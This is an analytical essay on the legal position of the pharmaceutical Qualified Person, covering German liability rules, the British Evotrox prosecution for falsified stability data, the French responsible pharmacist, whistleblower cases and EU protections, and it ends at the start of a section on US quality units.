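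A contract QP with five clients depends less on each of them, which may make it easier to refuse a batch. But someone who visits a factory one day a week is less likely to hear about a change of solvent or a faulty sensor from the people who work there. The contract therefore has to give the QP access to records and oblige the company to report changes. Being "continuously" available also has to mean more than being reachable by telephone. Israel, which modelled its role on the European one, allows companies to use a contracted QP but expects that person to work for them as much as their activities require. A company there with one QP must also have a named replacement, and it must notify the health ministry if the QP goes on holiday for more than 45 days.

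According to the ECA Foundation, most countries let a company nominate several QPs. Belgium recognises one for each manufacturing authorisation and treats the others as deputies.

Becoming a QP takes longer than the legal minimum suggests. In the Royal Society of Chemistry's *Protecting the quality of our medicines*, one QP described about three years of training and a continuing duty to keep up with new regulations and manufacturing processes. British companies sell training courses that candidates may find useful for the examination, but these are optional, according to the trade news item *QP Education and Qualification*. The testing and training company RSSL offers its *Pharmaceutical Law and Administration* module to candidates and existing QPs who want to refresh their knowledge.

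## Personal liability: German law and the Evotrox prosecution in Britain

A QP who has met every condition of education and experience may still certify a batch wrongly. EU law leaves most of the consequences to the Member States. There are four kinds, and a single bad batch can lead to all of them:

- Criminal liability: a court can fine or imprison the QP if prosecutors prove an offence.
- Administrative measures: a regulator can fine the QP, or make it impossible for the company to keep that person in the role.
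- Professional discipline: a chamber or society can reprimand or expel a QP who belongs to it.
- Civil claims: injured patients can sue for damages, and so can an employer that has had to recall the batch.

Germany has put many of these rules into one statute. In Britain, a company director who had also been the company's quality assurance manager received a suspended prison sentence after a prosecution over Evotrox, a thyroid medicine.

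### Which offences a German QP can commit

Sections 14, 15 and 19 of the German Medicines Act define the QP's position, according to the Federal Ministry of Health's English translation, *Medicinal Products Act* (2005), which includes amendments up to July 2023. Under section 14, a company cannot obtain a manufacturing authorisation without a reliable QP who has the knowledge described in section 15. Section 19 makes the QP responsible for ensuring that each batch complies with the rules on medicines, and for certifying this in a register before sale.

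Sections 95 to 97 set out the offences and fines but do not list a breach of section 19, so a false entry in the register is not a separate offence under them. Section 97 does allow fines for breaches of certain ordinances that refer to it. The lawyer Kügel (2022) explains in *Die sachkundige Person* that the detailed rules on release are in an ordinance on the manufacture of medicines. A QP might therefore be fined under section 97.

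More serious charges depend on the medicine itself. Section 8 prohibits making or selling a medicine whose quality is considerably reduced because it departs from recognised pharmaceutical rules. Section 5 prohibits putting on the market a medicine that scientists have good reason to suspect of causing more harm than doctors would tolerate. Breaking either prohibition is a crime under section 95.

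A QP can "manufacture" a medicine just by releasing it, because section 4 counts release as part of manufacturing. Kügel describes the release of each batch as the QP's central responsibility. A QP who releases a seriously substandard batch therefore seems to fall directly under section 8. Section 5 applies less directly, because the company keeps the packs for sale and ships them. Prosecutors would have to argue that the QP took part in this or negligently caused it.

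The maximum penalties depend on the offence and on the offender's state of mind:

| Section | Conduct relevant to a QP | Fault | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95(1) | Releasing a considerably substandard medicine; helping to market an unsafe one | Intent | Three years in prison or a fine |
| 95(3) | The same, in particularly serious cases | Intent | Ten years in prison, with a minimum of one |
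| 95(4) | The same as 95(1) | Negligence | One year in prison or a fine |
| 96 | Releasing a medicine with misleading information about its quality | Intent | One year in prison or a fine |
| 97 | The same as 96 | Negligence | A fine of €25,000 |

A fine under section 95 or 96 is a criminal penalty, which German courts calculate in days of income. A QP who earns €4,000 a month after tax and is fined 60 days' income would pay about €8,000. A fine under section 97 is administrative.

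### A careless certificate and a knowing one

Suppose a factory in Hesse makes blood-thinning tablets labelled 5 mg. The marketing authorisation allows between 4.75 and 5.25 mg. Because of a weighing error, one batch contains 8 mg per tablet, which could cause dangerous bleeding. The laboratory measures this correctly and puts the result in the batch record.

In the careless version, the QP signs after reading only the summary, on which a colleague has typed "complies". The tablets are clearly substandard, so the case depends on whether the QP was negligent. Annex 16 allows QPs to rely on other people's work if they have good reason to trust it. If a trained reviewer prepared the summary under a tested procedure and had made no such mistake before, the reviewer may be the only one at fault. But if the QP knew that the same reviewer had missed a failed result a month earlier, relying on the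 summary was careless. The QP then faces up to a year in prison, although a fine seems more likely for a first offence.

If the QP reads the result but signs anyway because the sales director has promised the tablets to a wholesaler, the starting point becomes three years. Under section 95(3), a case is usually particularly serious if the offender endangers the health of many people or exposes someone to a risk of death or serious injury. A QP who understood what 8 mg could do to patients would probably fall into this category and face between one and ten years. Section 95 also covers attempts, so the QP could still be punished if a warehouse clerk noticed the problem before the lorry left.

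Many real cases would lie between these two. A QP might hear that there was "something odd" about the batch and sign without looking, to avoid having to know. German courts treat people as acting intentionally if they recognise that a result is possible and accept it, but as only negligent if they recognise the danger and genuinely trust that all will be well. For the QP, the maximum sentence is three years for intent and one year for negligence. A court would have to infer the QP's state of mind from e-mails, colleagues' recollections and how the QP had dealt with earlier warnings.

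If the error is smaller and the tablets contain 4.7 mg, they still fail the specification and the QP must refuse them. A QP who certifies them anyway makes a false declaration, perhaps deliberately. But the quality is hardly "considerably" reduced, so section 95 probably does not apply. A prosecutor could argue that the label misleads buyers about the quality, which would bring the case under section 96. The severity of the German penalties thus depends more on the condition of the medicine than on whether the QP certified it honestly.

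If a patient is injured or dies, the general Criminal Code also applies. The maximum sentence is three years for negligently injuring someone and five for negligently causing a death. Prosecutors must then prove that the batch caused the harm, which is often the hardest part and would have been impossible for any one cancer patient who had taken contaminated valsartan. Section 95 can be breached without injuring a patient, but it requires fault, so it would hardly have applied to the QPs who certified valsartan before June 2018. A QP who knowingly certified a contaminated batch after the recalls would have been much more exposed to prosecution.

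### Unreliable QPs and the company's authorisation

A German regulator can act against a QP even if nobody prosecutes. Section 14 lists a QP's insufficient reliability as a ground for refusing a manufacturing authorisation. If a QP becomes unreliable later, section 18 requires the authority to revoke the authorisation, though it may suspend it instead. Either measure applies to the company, which can usually keep its authorisation by appointing another QP.

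Kügel points out that a company only has to notify the authority of its QP and needs no formal approval, whereas the ECA Foundation describes the local inspectorate as approving the nomination. The two may be much the same in practice, because an authority that objects can threaten the company's authorisation. The legal difference matters to a QP who wants to challenge the objection, since the authority may never have made a decision about the QP personally. Kügel notes that this raises procedural questions.

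According to Kügel, a QP is unreliable if he or she does not offer a constant guarantee of meeting the legal duties and handling medicines with the necessary care. Persistent carelessness at work can be enough. Offences outside the pharmaceutical field count only if they suggest that the person will not fulfil a QP's duties. Kügel's examples of possible signs of unreliability include serious crimes, frequent breaches of rules that carry penalties, and addiction to alcohol or drugs.

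The authority has to prove its case:

- It needs concrete, proven facts. Suspicion and rumour are not enough, and it cannot reject someone merely because it is unable to establish that the person is reliable.
- The courts can review its assessment in full.
- It must consider how the person is likely to behave in future, and its decision must be proportionate.

German prosecutors sometimes drop a case in return for a payment, without a conviction. Kügel writes that this alone is not evidence of unreliability, but the authority can examine the conduct behind the case and take it into account if the authority proves further misconduct. A QP who accepts such an offer after the careless certificate might therefore keep the job, but could lose it after a second mistake. German law seems to give QPs more protection than the EU directive requires, since the directive would let a state suspend a QP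 as soon as proceedings begin.

The Act requires the QP to be reliable and, since 2009, the applicant too, because managers have a decisive influence on quality. In a limited company, the authority examines the managing directors. If a company blames everything on its QP, the authority can therefore ask whether the people who run it are reliable. Kügel argues that the heads of production and quality control should meet the same standard.

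Professional chambers can separately discipline pharmacists, doctors and vets, but not chemists or biologists, as the ECA Foundation noted. A pharmacist who lost the licence to practise would not automatically cease to qualify as a QP, because section 15 accepts either the licence or a suitable degree. However, the reason for losing the licence would probably persuade the authority that the person was unreliable.

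### Who pays the patients

If a patient who took the 8 mg tablets has a stroke caused by bleeding, section 84 lets the patient claim from the company that put the medicine on the market under its name, without proving that anyone was at fault. If the tablets were capable of causing the stroke in the circumstances, the Act presumes that they did, unless something else could also have caused it.

This liability is limited to €600,000, or €36,000 a year, for one person, and to €120 million, or €7.2 million a year, for everyone harmed by the same medicine. The company must have insurance or a bank guarantee for these sums, and selling a medicine without this cover is an offence.

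The Act leaves other claims open, so the patient could also sue the QP under general civil law. There is normally little reason to do so, since the patient would have to prove negligence and the QP has far less money than the company's insurer. The Act's limits on compensation can provide a reason. If 1,000 patients each suffered losses of €200,000, the total would be €200 million, and each would receive only €120,000 under the Act. To recover the remaining €80,000, they would have to prove that someone was at fault. Most would still pursue the company, which according to Kügel is liable for poor organisation if a QP's continuing failure to perform their duties harms someone.

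A QP is probably at greater risk from a claim by the employer. German labour courts divide losses such as the cost of a recall according to fault. An employee pays nothing for slight negligence, a share for ordinary negligence, and normally the full amount for gross negligence or intent. After gross negligence, the courts can reduce the amount if it is far out of proportion to the salary, as a €2 million loss would be for a QP earning €90,000 a year. If a patient sues an employee directly, the employee can require the employer to cover its share.

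The careless QP would therefore pay part of the loss at most, unless the court considered it grossly negligent to sign without opening the record. The knowing QP would owe the full €2 million. Insurance would hardly help the knowing QP, because German law releases a liability insurer if the insured person caused the damage intentionally. The Act requires cover for the company's obligations but does not require a QP to have a policy.

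These labour-law rules protect employees but not independent contractors. A contractor who serves five small companies as their QP depends on the limits in each contract and on his or her own insurance, and may therefore have to pay much more than an employee for a careless signature.

### The falsified stability data for Evotrox

Evotrox was an oral solution of levothyroxine, a hormone for people with an underactive thyroid. Kappin Ltd obtained marketing authorisations for three strengths in 2006. As with every medicine, the company had to show how long the product remained stable, which determined its shelf life. If a solution degrades faster than the company claims, a patient who opens a bottle near the end of its shelf life gets a lower dose than the label states.

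According to the MHRA's *Disgraced company director convicted of falsifying medicine quality data*, the application of 17 May 2006 included false laboratory values for the solution's acidity (pH) and active substance content.

In 2008, the regulator received reports that Evotrox was not stable for its full shelf life and began to investigate. Kamlesh Vaghjiani was then Kappin's quality assurance manager and was also a director at some point. Kappin continued to send false data during the investigation, including chromatography data between 21 and 26 November 2011. Chromatography separates the substances in a sample, so it can show how much of the hormone is left and what it has turned into.

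The MHRA discovered the fraud by testing the medicine independently and analysing data recovered from laboratory computers. Its investigators had to go through thousands of data files. It ended the marketing authorisations in 2013 and later brought criminal charges. Vaghjiani and the company changed their pleas to guilty in October 2023, and Southwark Crown Court in London sentenced them on 15 March 2024:

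- Vaghjiani received eight months in prison on one count and seven on the other. The terms ran concurrently, and the court suspended them for 18 months, so he would go to prison only if he reoffended or broke any conditions in that time.
- He and the company each received a fine of £50,000.
- They had already paid a confiscation order of £1,075,589.88, which represented Kappin's profit from the crime.
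- Kappin also had to pay £82,262.20 towards the costs of the prosecution.

The payments came to about £1.26 million, most of it money the company should not have earned. The MHRA found no evidence that Evotrox had harmed patients. It described the case as the first successful British prosecution of a manufacturer for knowingly giving it false data to obtain a marketing authorisation. Almost 18 years passed between the false application and the sentence.

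### Was the convicted manager a QP?

The MHRA describes Vaghjiani as a former director and quality assurance manager. A quality assurance manager may also be a QP, but the MHRA does not say whether he was one. It does not name the person who certified the Evotrox batches or report any measure against that person. The only defendants it mentions are Vaghjiani and the company.

The convictions did not depend on who the QP was, because both counts concerned data that the company gave to the regulator, not the certification of a batch. If the QP was someone else, that person could have certified every batch in good faith. A fresh bottle may well have met its specification when the QP signed, and the false shelf life would have been part of the marketing authorisation that the QP had to check it against. As with valsartan, the certificate would have been correct although the authorisation was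 not, but here someone had deliberately deceived the regulator.

One check, the continuing tests on stored samples, might have revealed the fraud. Annex 16 now makes the QP responsible for ensuring that these tests still support certification. If Kappin's tests were genuine, an attentive QP would have seen the hormone content fall below its limit before the expiry date. If someone had falsified them too, the QP would have had to look at the raw data on the laboratory computers, where the MHRA found its evidence. If the QP helped to falsify the data, the certificates were also dishonest.

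In Germany, prosecutors could have charged the false application under section 96, which covers incorrect information in a marketing authorisation application and carries a maximum of one year in prison. They would have needed section 95 to charge the sale of bottles that had lost much of their strength. A German court could therefore have imposed the British sentence of eight months for the false data alone.

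### The record of sanctions

British prosecutors have also prosecuted a manufacturer over the quality of a single medicine. A child who took magnesium glycerophosphate to prevent seizures had several and went to hospital. Syri Ltd, a London company, had made the medicine to prescription, and it contained only about 12% of the intended amount. Aylesbury Crown Court fined the company £51,000 and ordered it to pay £104,898 in costs, according to Pharmacy Business' *Pharmaceutical company Syri fined for manufacturing defective medicine*.

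The prosecutor, Laura Walters, said that this was not an isolated mistake, although the charge concerned only one incident. In the MHRA's *Pharmaceutical company fined for manufacturing defective medicine*, she called such prosecutions "thankfully rare". She was referring to cases like this one, in which the defendant was a company, so her remark does not show how often authorities prosecute QPs. Medicines made to an individual prescription can fall outside the rules on certification, and Syri's may not have needed a QP's signature.

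Sanctions against QPs are hard to count, partly because Article 52 of the directive does not oblige Member States to publish the measures they take. In Germany, a regulator that objects to a QP can press the company, which may then replace the person without any formal decision. Even a well-publicised criminal case may leave the defendant's status unclear, as the Evotrox announcement does. Disputes do reach the German courts, which Kügel reports have recently clarified several questions about the qualifications of QPs.

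Even a full list of sanctions would be hard to interpret. If a country had punished two QPs in ten years, its QPs might rarely make serious mistakes, or its authorities might rarely discover them. Researchers would have to compare the sanctions with recalls caused by faults that the QP could have seen in the records to tell which was true.

### Deterrent or scapegoat

Supporters of personal liability can argue that it makes QPs more willing to refuse a bad batch. A sales director who wants the batch released can promise to cover the cost of a recall, but the QP would still have to serve any prison sentence. The QP can also cite section 95 as a reason for refusing, so that the refusal does not seem stubborn. This is plausible, but neither the German provisions nor the two British cases offer a way to measure the effect, because nobody records the bad batches that QPs refused out of fear of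 punishment.

The Evotrox case suggests that the threat of prosecution has limits. Submitting false data about a medicine could already lead to prosecution, but the company submitted more in November 2011, three years after the investigation had begun. Deterrence usually depends more on the likelihood of being caught than on the length of the sentence. The regulator took five years to end the authorisations, and the courts took about another decade to finish the case. However, some other companies may have stayed honest partly because they feared being caught, which a single prosecution cannot show.

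The opposite worry is that the Qualified Person becomes a scapegoat. The register names one person, while the causes of a bad batch may be spread over several sites and dozens of people. German law makes this worse in one respect, because its courts cannot convict a company of a crime. British prosecutors could charge Syri itself. In a German case over the same medicine, the company would face at most an administrative fine and the loss of its profits. Prosecutors would have to look for individuals to charge, and the Qualified Person who signed the register would be an obvious one to investigate first.

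The requirement of fault is the QP's best protection in court. To secure a conviction of the Hessian QP, a prosecutor must show what he or she knew or should have noticed, and a signature alone is not enough. The British cases do not fit the scapegoat theory either. In one, the court sentenced a director who pleaded guilty to falsifying data, and in the other it fined the company. But these are only two cases, and the regulator chose to publicise them, so they do not show how authorities usually treat QPs.

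Outside the criminal courts, the worry is more convincing. If an authority doubts that a factory is reliable, the easiest way for the company to reassure it may be to dismiss the QP and present the problem as solved. The QP may then find it hard to get another nomination, even if no court or chamber has examined the facts. An authority can counter this by examining the managers' reliability too, but only if it knows enough about the company to suspect them.

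The German Act also enforces the duties of the QP and the company unequally. Section 13 requires the holder of a manufacturing authorisation to provide the necessary technical aids and enable the QP to do the job, but sections 95 to 97 do not list a breach of this duty as an offence. A manager who hides a failed test result from the QP and lets the batch go on sale can still commit a crime under section 95. But a manager who gives the QP 20 minutes per batch, or delays access to the laboratory's files, commits no offence under these sections, while a QP who signs under such conditions risks a conviction for negligence. The QP's safest course is to refuse to sign until the company provides the time and the records, which may lead to a dispute with the employer.

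## Independence from the employer: the responsible pharmacist in France

A QP who refuses to certify a batch is usually refusing the company that pays his or her salary. The European Parliament and Council did little about this in the 2001 directive. They did not limit the reasons for which a company may dismiss its QP, or specify whom the QP should report to. Two short provisions touch on the relationship:

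- Article 46(e) obliges the holder of the manufacturing authorisation to enable the QP to carry out the duties, "for example by placing at his disposal all the necessary facilities".
- Article 46(c) obliges the holder to notify the competent authority of a change of QP, in advance if it is planned and immediately if it is not.

A QP who cannot get the laboratory's raw data could rely on Article 46(e). The article would be harder to use against a threat of dismissal. An inspector might argue that a company that threatens its QP is not enabling the QP to work, but any sanction would fall on the company and would not restore a dismissed QP's job.

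Under Article 46(c), the regulator learns when a QP leaves suddenly, and an inspector may telephone to ask about it. However, the company does not have to explain why the QP left, and nobody has to ask the QP. Article 48(2) allows the owner of a small company to be its QP. No one can dismiss such an owner for refusing a batch, but the owner bears the loss when the batch is wasted.

Chapter 1 of the EU's GMP guidelines gives senior management ultimate responsibility for an effective quality system with enough resources and clearly defined authority. Chapter 2 requires an organisation chart that shows the QP's position, written job descriptions, and adequate authority for people in responsible posts. The heads of production and quality control must be independent of each other. Neither chapter requires the QP to report to the top of the company. A QP may therefore report to a quality manager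 who reports to a site director, whose bonus may depend on how many packs the site ships.

### An executive who must be a pharmacist

French law places the responsibility much higher in the company. Every pharmaceutical company in France, whatever part of the business it is in, needs a responsible pharmacist, or *pharmacien responsable* (Perroy 2017, *Le pharmacien responsable de l'exploitant*). This person must hold one of the company's top offices, according to a law firm's translation of the rule (French Business Law, *Article R5124-34 of the French Public Health Code*). In an ordinary public limited company, the pharmacist must be the chief executive or a deputy chief executive, and in a limited liability company, a manager. The articles of association must allow the pharmacist to carry out all the duties in practice.

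French Business Law's *Article R5124-36 of the French Public Health Code* sets out the responsible pharmacist's duties. The pharmacist organises and supervises all the company's pharmaceutical work, including manufacture, storage, advertising, side-effect monitoring and recalls, and signs applications for marketing authorisations after reading the file.

Some of the powers are particularly useful in a dispute. The responsible pharmacist takes part in any management or board discussion that may affect the role's duties, and has authority over the pharmacists who run individual sites or assist there. The company needs the responsible pharmacist's approval to recruit these pharmacists and must consult him or her before dismissing one.

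The company has a month to notify the national medicines agency, ANSM, of a new responsible pharmacist. According to French Business Law's *Article R5124-35*, it must also send the pharmacists' professional order a copy of the document that appoints the pharmacist and sets out the remit. The pharmacist must be on the order's register first, and the certificate of registration is the only supporting document ANSM asks for. The rules apply to public bodies too. When Santé publique France, the national public health agency, appointed a responsible pharmacist in 2020, it gave the pharmacist a seat on its management committee.

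A company can use a contract QP, but it cannot hire a consultancy to fill the post of responsible pharmacist. The pharmacist must practise personally, according to *Pharmacien Responsable & Pharmacien Responsable Intérimaire* (2017), a guide from the professional order, the Ordre national des pharmaciens. The company must also appoint an interim pharmacist, who may be a consultant, to take over all the duties during absences of up to a year. If the responsible pharmacist leaves for good, the company must appoint a successor without delay. The order advises against combining the post with that of production director, although no law forbids it.

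### How the role relates to the QP

Perroy warns international groups not to treat the French responsible pharmacist as just the local name for the EU's QP. A company that makes or imports medicines needs a QP to certify its batches. A French company that only markets medicines has no batches to certify, but it still needs a responsible pharmacist to answer for its advertising, safety monitoring and recalls. Perroy insists that this pharmacist must have the final decision on any recall in France, even if a parent company abroad holds the marketing authorisation.

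In French companies that make or import medicines, the QP's duties are part of the responsible pharmacist's broader role. The responsible pharmacist usually certifies batches personally or delegates this to a pharmacist at the site. Only pharmacists can hold the post, so it is closed to the chemists and biologists who can become QPs elsewhere under Article 49.

A responsible pharmacist who delegates remains responsible. The order's guide describes a 1980 case in which the responsible pharmacist lived far from the factory and dealt with it only by telephone. The company sold a defective batch that the pharmacist had not checked. The Paris appeal court convicted the pharmacist and disregarded the delegation because the colleague who had received it did not meet the conditions.

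The French system creates a practical difficulty for groups with headquarters outside France. The head office may decide to stop selling a product, change a process or correct a leaflet, while the responsible pharmacist has to answer to ANSM for the consequences in France. The role is of little use if nobody in the group tells the pharmacist about such decisions. Perroy therefore recommends contracts that give the pharmacist the marketing authorisation file, news of events in other markets, and the right to audit partners or at least read the audit reports.

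### When management and the pharmacist disagree

Suppose a French company has changed the preservative in a cough syrup, and ANSM has not yet approved the change. The managing director wants to ship the first five batches because the pharmacies are running out. The responsible pharmacist refuses. Under Article R5124-36, the pharmacist should:

1. report to the other executives any obstacle to his or her work
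2. take part in the meeting at which management decides about the batches
3. inform the head of ANSM if management and the pharmacist still disagree about the public health rules.

The responsible pharmacist must contact ANSM and can tell a manager who objects that the code requires it. EU law places no such duty on a QP in the same position, so a manager can regard a QP's call to the regulator as a hostile act. However, Article R5124-36 sets no deadline and does not oblige the company to wait for ANSM's answer before shipping.

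In 1992 Jean-Pierre Foucher, a member of the French parliament, asked for a fairer system for industry pharmacists who commit a professional fault on the orders of a superior who is not a pharmacist. He said that if they obeyed, the Ordre des pharmaciens, their professional body, could suspend them or ban them from practising, and if they refused, they could lose their jobs. The health minister replied, in a text published with the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 58530*, that a responsible pharmacist who followed such an order would breach the profession's rules and would automatically be liable. The minister did not mention the risk of dismissal.

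The rules of professional conduct support the minister's answer. Article R4235-3 of the French Public Health Code, as given by French Business Law, says that pharmacists may not give up their independence in any form and must refuse to issue a "certificate of convenience". A batch certificate signed to please the sales department seems to fit that description. According to the Ordre national des pharmaciens, a patient, another pharmacist, the head of ANSM or a public prosecutor can bring a disciplinary complaint. Perroy notes that the penalties go up to a permanent ban on practising pharmacy.

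### The pharmacist who wrote letters

The best-documented French conflict ended in the appeal court in Lyon on 24 November 1992, a few months after Foucher's question. A company had started selling a medicine without a marketing authorisation. Its responsible pharmacist objected in many letters to the general management, but did not alert the authorities until two months after the medicine had gone on sale.

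The court convicted the pharmacist anyway and imposed a criminal fine. It found no proof that the pharmacist had used the full authority of the position to get the medicine withdrawn, and it gave no credit for the alert because it came so late. Only the company had to pay damages for unfair competition.

The Ordre national des pharmaciens concludes that opposing the employer does not release the pharmacist from liability, even if the opposition is repeated and documented. French courts presume that responsible pharmacists are criminally liable for breaches of public health rules within their role, so pharmacists must prove they were not at fault. The order considers this difficult in practice because a breach almost always looks like a failure of supervision. A German QP is better protected, because the prosecutor must prove at least negligence.

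In 1995 France's highest criminal court confirmed the presumption but limited it to public health. It cleared a responsible pharmacist over an employee's death at work because workplace safety was not part of the pharmacist's remit. The order cautions that the case law is old and sparse, and that this is the highest court's only judgment on the question.

The Lyon judgment is harsh, but it follows from the French model. An ordinary employee who writes ten letters may have done everything possible, whereas a company officer in charge of distribution and recalls could probably have told the warehouse to stop, or at least called the regulator before the launch. It is unclear whether the warehouse would have obeyed. The court's reasoning is fair only if the pharmacist actually had the authority the code confers, but management had already ignored the letters.

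ANSM and the order also had doubts about this authority, and in March 2016 they wrote to the presidents, responsible pharmacists and legal departments of pharmaceutical companies. According to the letter, which Perroy reproduces in full, they were increasingly hearing about the place companies gave the responsible pharmacist and the effects on the quality of medicines. They asked companies to show the pharmacist's position, delegations and links to other departments clearly on the organisation chart. The pharmacist had to be able to take any decision on products and pharmaceutical work independently. The letter suggests that the rules on company office had not been enough.

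### Removing a responsible pharmacist

The weakest part of the French model is that a company officer is easier to remove than an employee. The order's guide explains that the articles of association or the appointment decision set the conditions for removal. Some companies need a good reason to remove their responsible pharmacist, but in practice they can often do it at will. A pharmacist who is removed in a humiliating way can claim damages. The pharmacist can resign just as freely, usually without notice.

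The pharmacist's financial position is also worse than an employee's. The company does not have to pay the pharmacist for holding the office, although the two can agree a fee. A pharmacist who is removed cannot claim public unemployment benefit for that post, so any cover has to be private and arranged beforehand. Many pharmacists also have an employment contract for different work in the same company. Labour law protects that contract, and the company has to end it separately. Insurance for company officers usually covers claims about the time in office, but not criminal penalties or intentional acts.

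French rules offer one form of recourse that the EU directive does not. Under French Business Law's *Article R5124-37*, a responsible pharmacist whose company ends or does not renew the appointment can take the matter to the professional order, which hears both sides and gives an opinion on whether the pharmacist failed in the duties owed to public health. A favourable opinion might help the pharmacist find another post or claim damages. But the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, ruled in 2011 that the opinion does not bind the courts, and the order cannot reinstate the pharmacist.

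A parent company that owns all the shares of its French subsidiary can therefore appoint an executive with wide legal powers and replace that executive at a single meeting. It must then find another pharmacist at once, which is inconvenient, but large groups employ several.

### Pressure and dismissal in other cases

Several employment cases from Ireland and Britain show how pressure over regulatory work can lead to a dispute. None of the employees was a QP, but they had comparable reasons to disagree with their managers.

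Anne O'Connell Solicitors' *WRC Awards €8,000 for Penalisation of a Whistleblower* concerns a manager at Roche's Irish subsidiary who was responsible for monitoring side effects. In May 2019 he made a protected disclosure about the company's marketing materials. He claimed that the subsidiary's former head had pressed him to "lie" to the medicines regulator, according to The Irish Times' *Pharma giant Roche ordered to pay whistleblower €8,000 for penalising him* (2023). The adjudicator found that the company had penalised him for the disclosure, and criticised the former head for trying to get staff to "agree on a version of events" before an inspection. RTÉ's *Roche must pay whistleblower €8,000 compensation* reported that the company had to pay €8,000 but that the adjudicator rejected the claim for unfair dismissal.

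The Workplace Relations Commission's *Adjudication Officer Decision* concerns an Irish case heard in January 2026. The claimant was the interim quality manager of a company that was setting up an Irish site for veterinary medicines. She said that just before the regulator's audit in April 2024, two colleagues left her alone with a third, who stood over her and pressed her to sign a document. She said a different version had already been approved in a practice audit. She signed under protest. In August she told a non-executive director about it, and about two weeks later the company dismissed her.

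The chief executive denied any connection. He described her as "not a good fit" and said that the working relationship had broken down. He cited in particular her refusal to sign off an employee's training, which he considered adequate, and said that this was in effect "insubordination". He accepted that the company had neither warned her nor started a disciplinary procedure. She replied that she had been "refusing to sign something that I believed was not compliant".

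The two sides disagreed about the reason for the dismissal, but the employer's own explanation included a refused signature. Few companies would state in writing that they dismissed a QP for refusing to certify a batch. It is much easier to cite trust, tone or inflexibility, and a QP who has argued with production for months may well have been difficult to work with.

Protection is also weaker for new employees. The claimant had worked as an employee for less than nine months, and Irish law normally protects employees against unfair dismissal only after a year, so she had to prove that she was dismissed because of her disclosure. A newly appointed QP would be in the same position, at a time when he or she knows the factory least and the company may be most eager to ship.

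In Britain, Employment Cases Update's *Blackbay Ventures Ltd T/A Chemistree v Gahir* concerns the pharmacist in charge of a retail pharmacy, who had questioned its practices. The tribunal decided that the company had dismissed her mainly because of her disclosures, which made the dismissal automatically unfair. The appeal tribunal upheld this but overturned the finding that she had also suffered unlawful treatment by having to keep working while the company failed to deal with her concerns.

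Rulings like these cannot show how often companies press QPs to release a batch. A QP who gives in has nothing to sue over, and one who leaves after a settlement has usually agreed not to discuss it. Even an anonymous survey would miss some of the problem, because a QP who has never refused a batch may not know how the company would react.

### Protection under three other EU rules

EU legislators have protected people in similar jobs. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to have a person responsible for regulatory compliance, who must ensure that devices are properly checked before release. Under Article 15, this person must not suffer any disadvantage within the organisation for properly carrying out these duties, whether or not they are an employee. A company that makes both an injectable medicine and the pump that delivers it may therefore have to protect the person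 responsible for the pump's compliance but not the QP who certifies the medicine.

The General Data Protection Regulation has stronger rules for data protection officers, who monitor how an organisation handles personal data. The employer may not instruct the officer on how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. National law can add further protection, and Germany requires a serious reason for dismissing many of these officers. The EU's Court of Justice accepted such a rule in 2022, provided that it does not prevent the removal of an officer who is no longer qualified or does not fulfil the duties of the role.

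The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 applies to a wide range of people, including contractors and members of a company's management. It covers reports of breaches of EU rules on the safety of medicines, so it can protect QPs and French responsible pharmacists. In France, the protection comes from a general statute on whistleblowers, which Parliament revised in 2022 to implement the directive.

| Person | Protection | Main weakness |
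|---|---|---|
| QP | None in the 2001 directive | Depends on national law and the contract |
| French responsible pharmacist | Company office, authority and access to ANSM | Company can often remove the pharmacist at will |
| Person responsible for medical devices | No disadvantage for doing the job properly | Article 15 does not say who must prove the reason |
| Data protection officer | No instructions, and no dismissal or penalty for doing the job | Employer can still give another reason |
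| Whistleblower | No retaliation for reporting a breach, and the employer must justify the measure | Person must have made a report |

The reversal of the burden of proof would help a QP most. If a company dismisses a QP who has reported a breach, the court must presume that the dismissal was retaliation unless the company proves it had good grounds. Relying on a vague remark about a poor fit would be risky for the employer.

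But the QP must have reported something to be protected. Someone who leaves the register blank, tells the production manager that the batch "needs another look" and loses the job a month later may not count as a whistleblower. A safer course is to write to senior management through the company's reporting channel, describing the breach and explaining the refusal. The QP can also go directly to the regulator, because the directive does not require an internal report first. The QP must have had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true, so an honest mistake does not end the protection.

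A rule like the one for medical devices would cover the refusal itself, but the parties could still dispute whether the QP had acted "properly". It should be possible to dismiss a QP who rejects sound batches every week because of minor typing errors, since patients also suffer if they cannot get their medicine. The data protection rule raises the same difficulty, and in both cases a court would have to examine the QP's decisions.

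### Is the power to refuse enough?

The case for leaving the QP without special protection rests on the QP's signature, without which no company may sell a batch in the EU. GMP Compliance's *Will the EU Concept of a Qualified Person spread the World?* describes the certifying QP's central responsibility as withholding that signature until the necessary assurance exists. A manager who wants the batch released has to persuade the QP. If the company dismisses the QP, it has to notify the regulator, and the successor takes on the same personal risk when signing.

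How well this works depends partly on how many QPs the company has. If a company that makes two batches a week dismisses its only QP and needs three months to find a successor, about 26 batches will wait in the warehouse, so the QP has a strong position. If the company has four QPs, a colleague can certify the disputed batch the next morning, and the company can dismiss the QP who refused by the end of the month. The register required by Article 51 is for certified batches, so the refusal need not appear in it, and the colleague may be told only that the first QP was busy.

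A company can also put pressure on a QP without asking for a false signature. It can give the work to another QP, shorten the time for reviewing records, or let a contract QP's agreement expire. The employer controls the QP's salary, workload and next contract, and the QP has power only over individual batches.

In well-run companies, many QPs probably do refuse batches and keep their posts, because the company would rather lose a batch than its authorisation. But those QPs need protection least. A QP who refuses a batch is less secure in a company with debts and a late shipment, and the Lyon pharmacist had more formal authority than most QPs have.

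Legislators could make the power more useful without copying the whole French system. They could require a company that replaces its QP to give the reason, and the regulator to offer the departing QP a confidential conversation. They could also borrow the wording from the Medical Device Regulation. The two main additions to the QP rules in the 2026 directive do not concern dismissal, so for now a QP who expects trouble should put each refusal in writing and keep to what the records show. The Lyon case suggests putting the refusal in writing before the batch leaves the warehouse.

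## The United States: quality units and liable executives

In the United States, a company's quality unit approves or rejects each batch of medicine, and the law does not require a named individual to certify it. If a bad batch goes on sale, federal prosecutors can charge the company's executives with a crime, including executives who had never heard of the batch. The EU gives the QP both the power to stop a batch and much of the personal risk, whereas in the United States much of that risk falls on the people who manage the quality unit.

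### How a quality unit releases a batch

The American GMP rules are in Parts 210 and 211 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Section 211.22, *Responsibilities of quality control unit* (eCFR), requires a manufacturer to have a unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, containers, labels, partly made products and finished medicines. The unit also approves or rejects batches that another company makes under contract, and every procedure or specification that affects quality. The company must put the unit's duties in writing.

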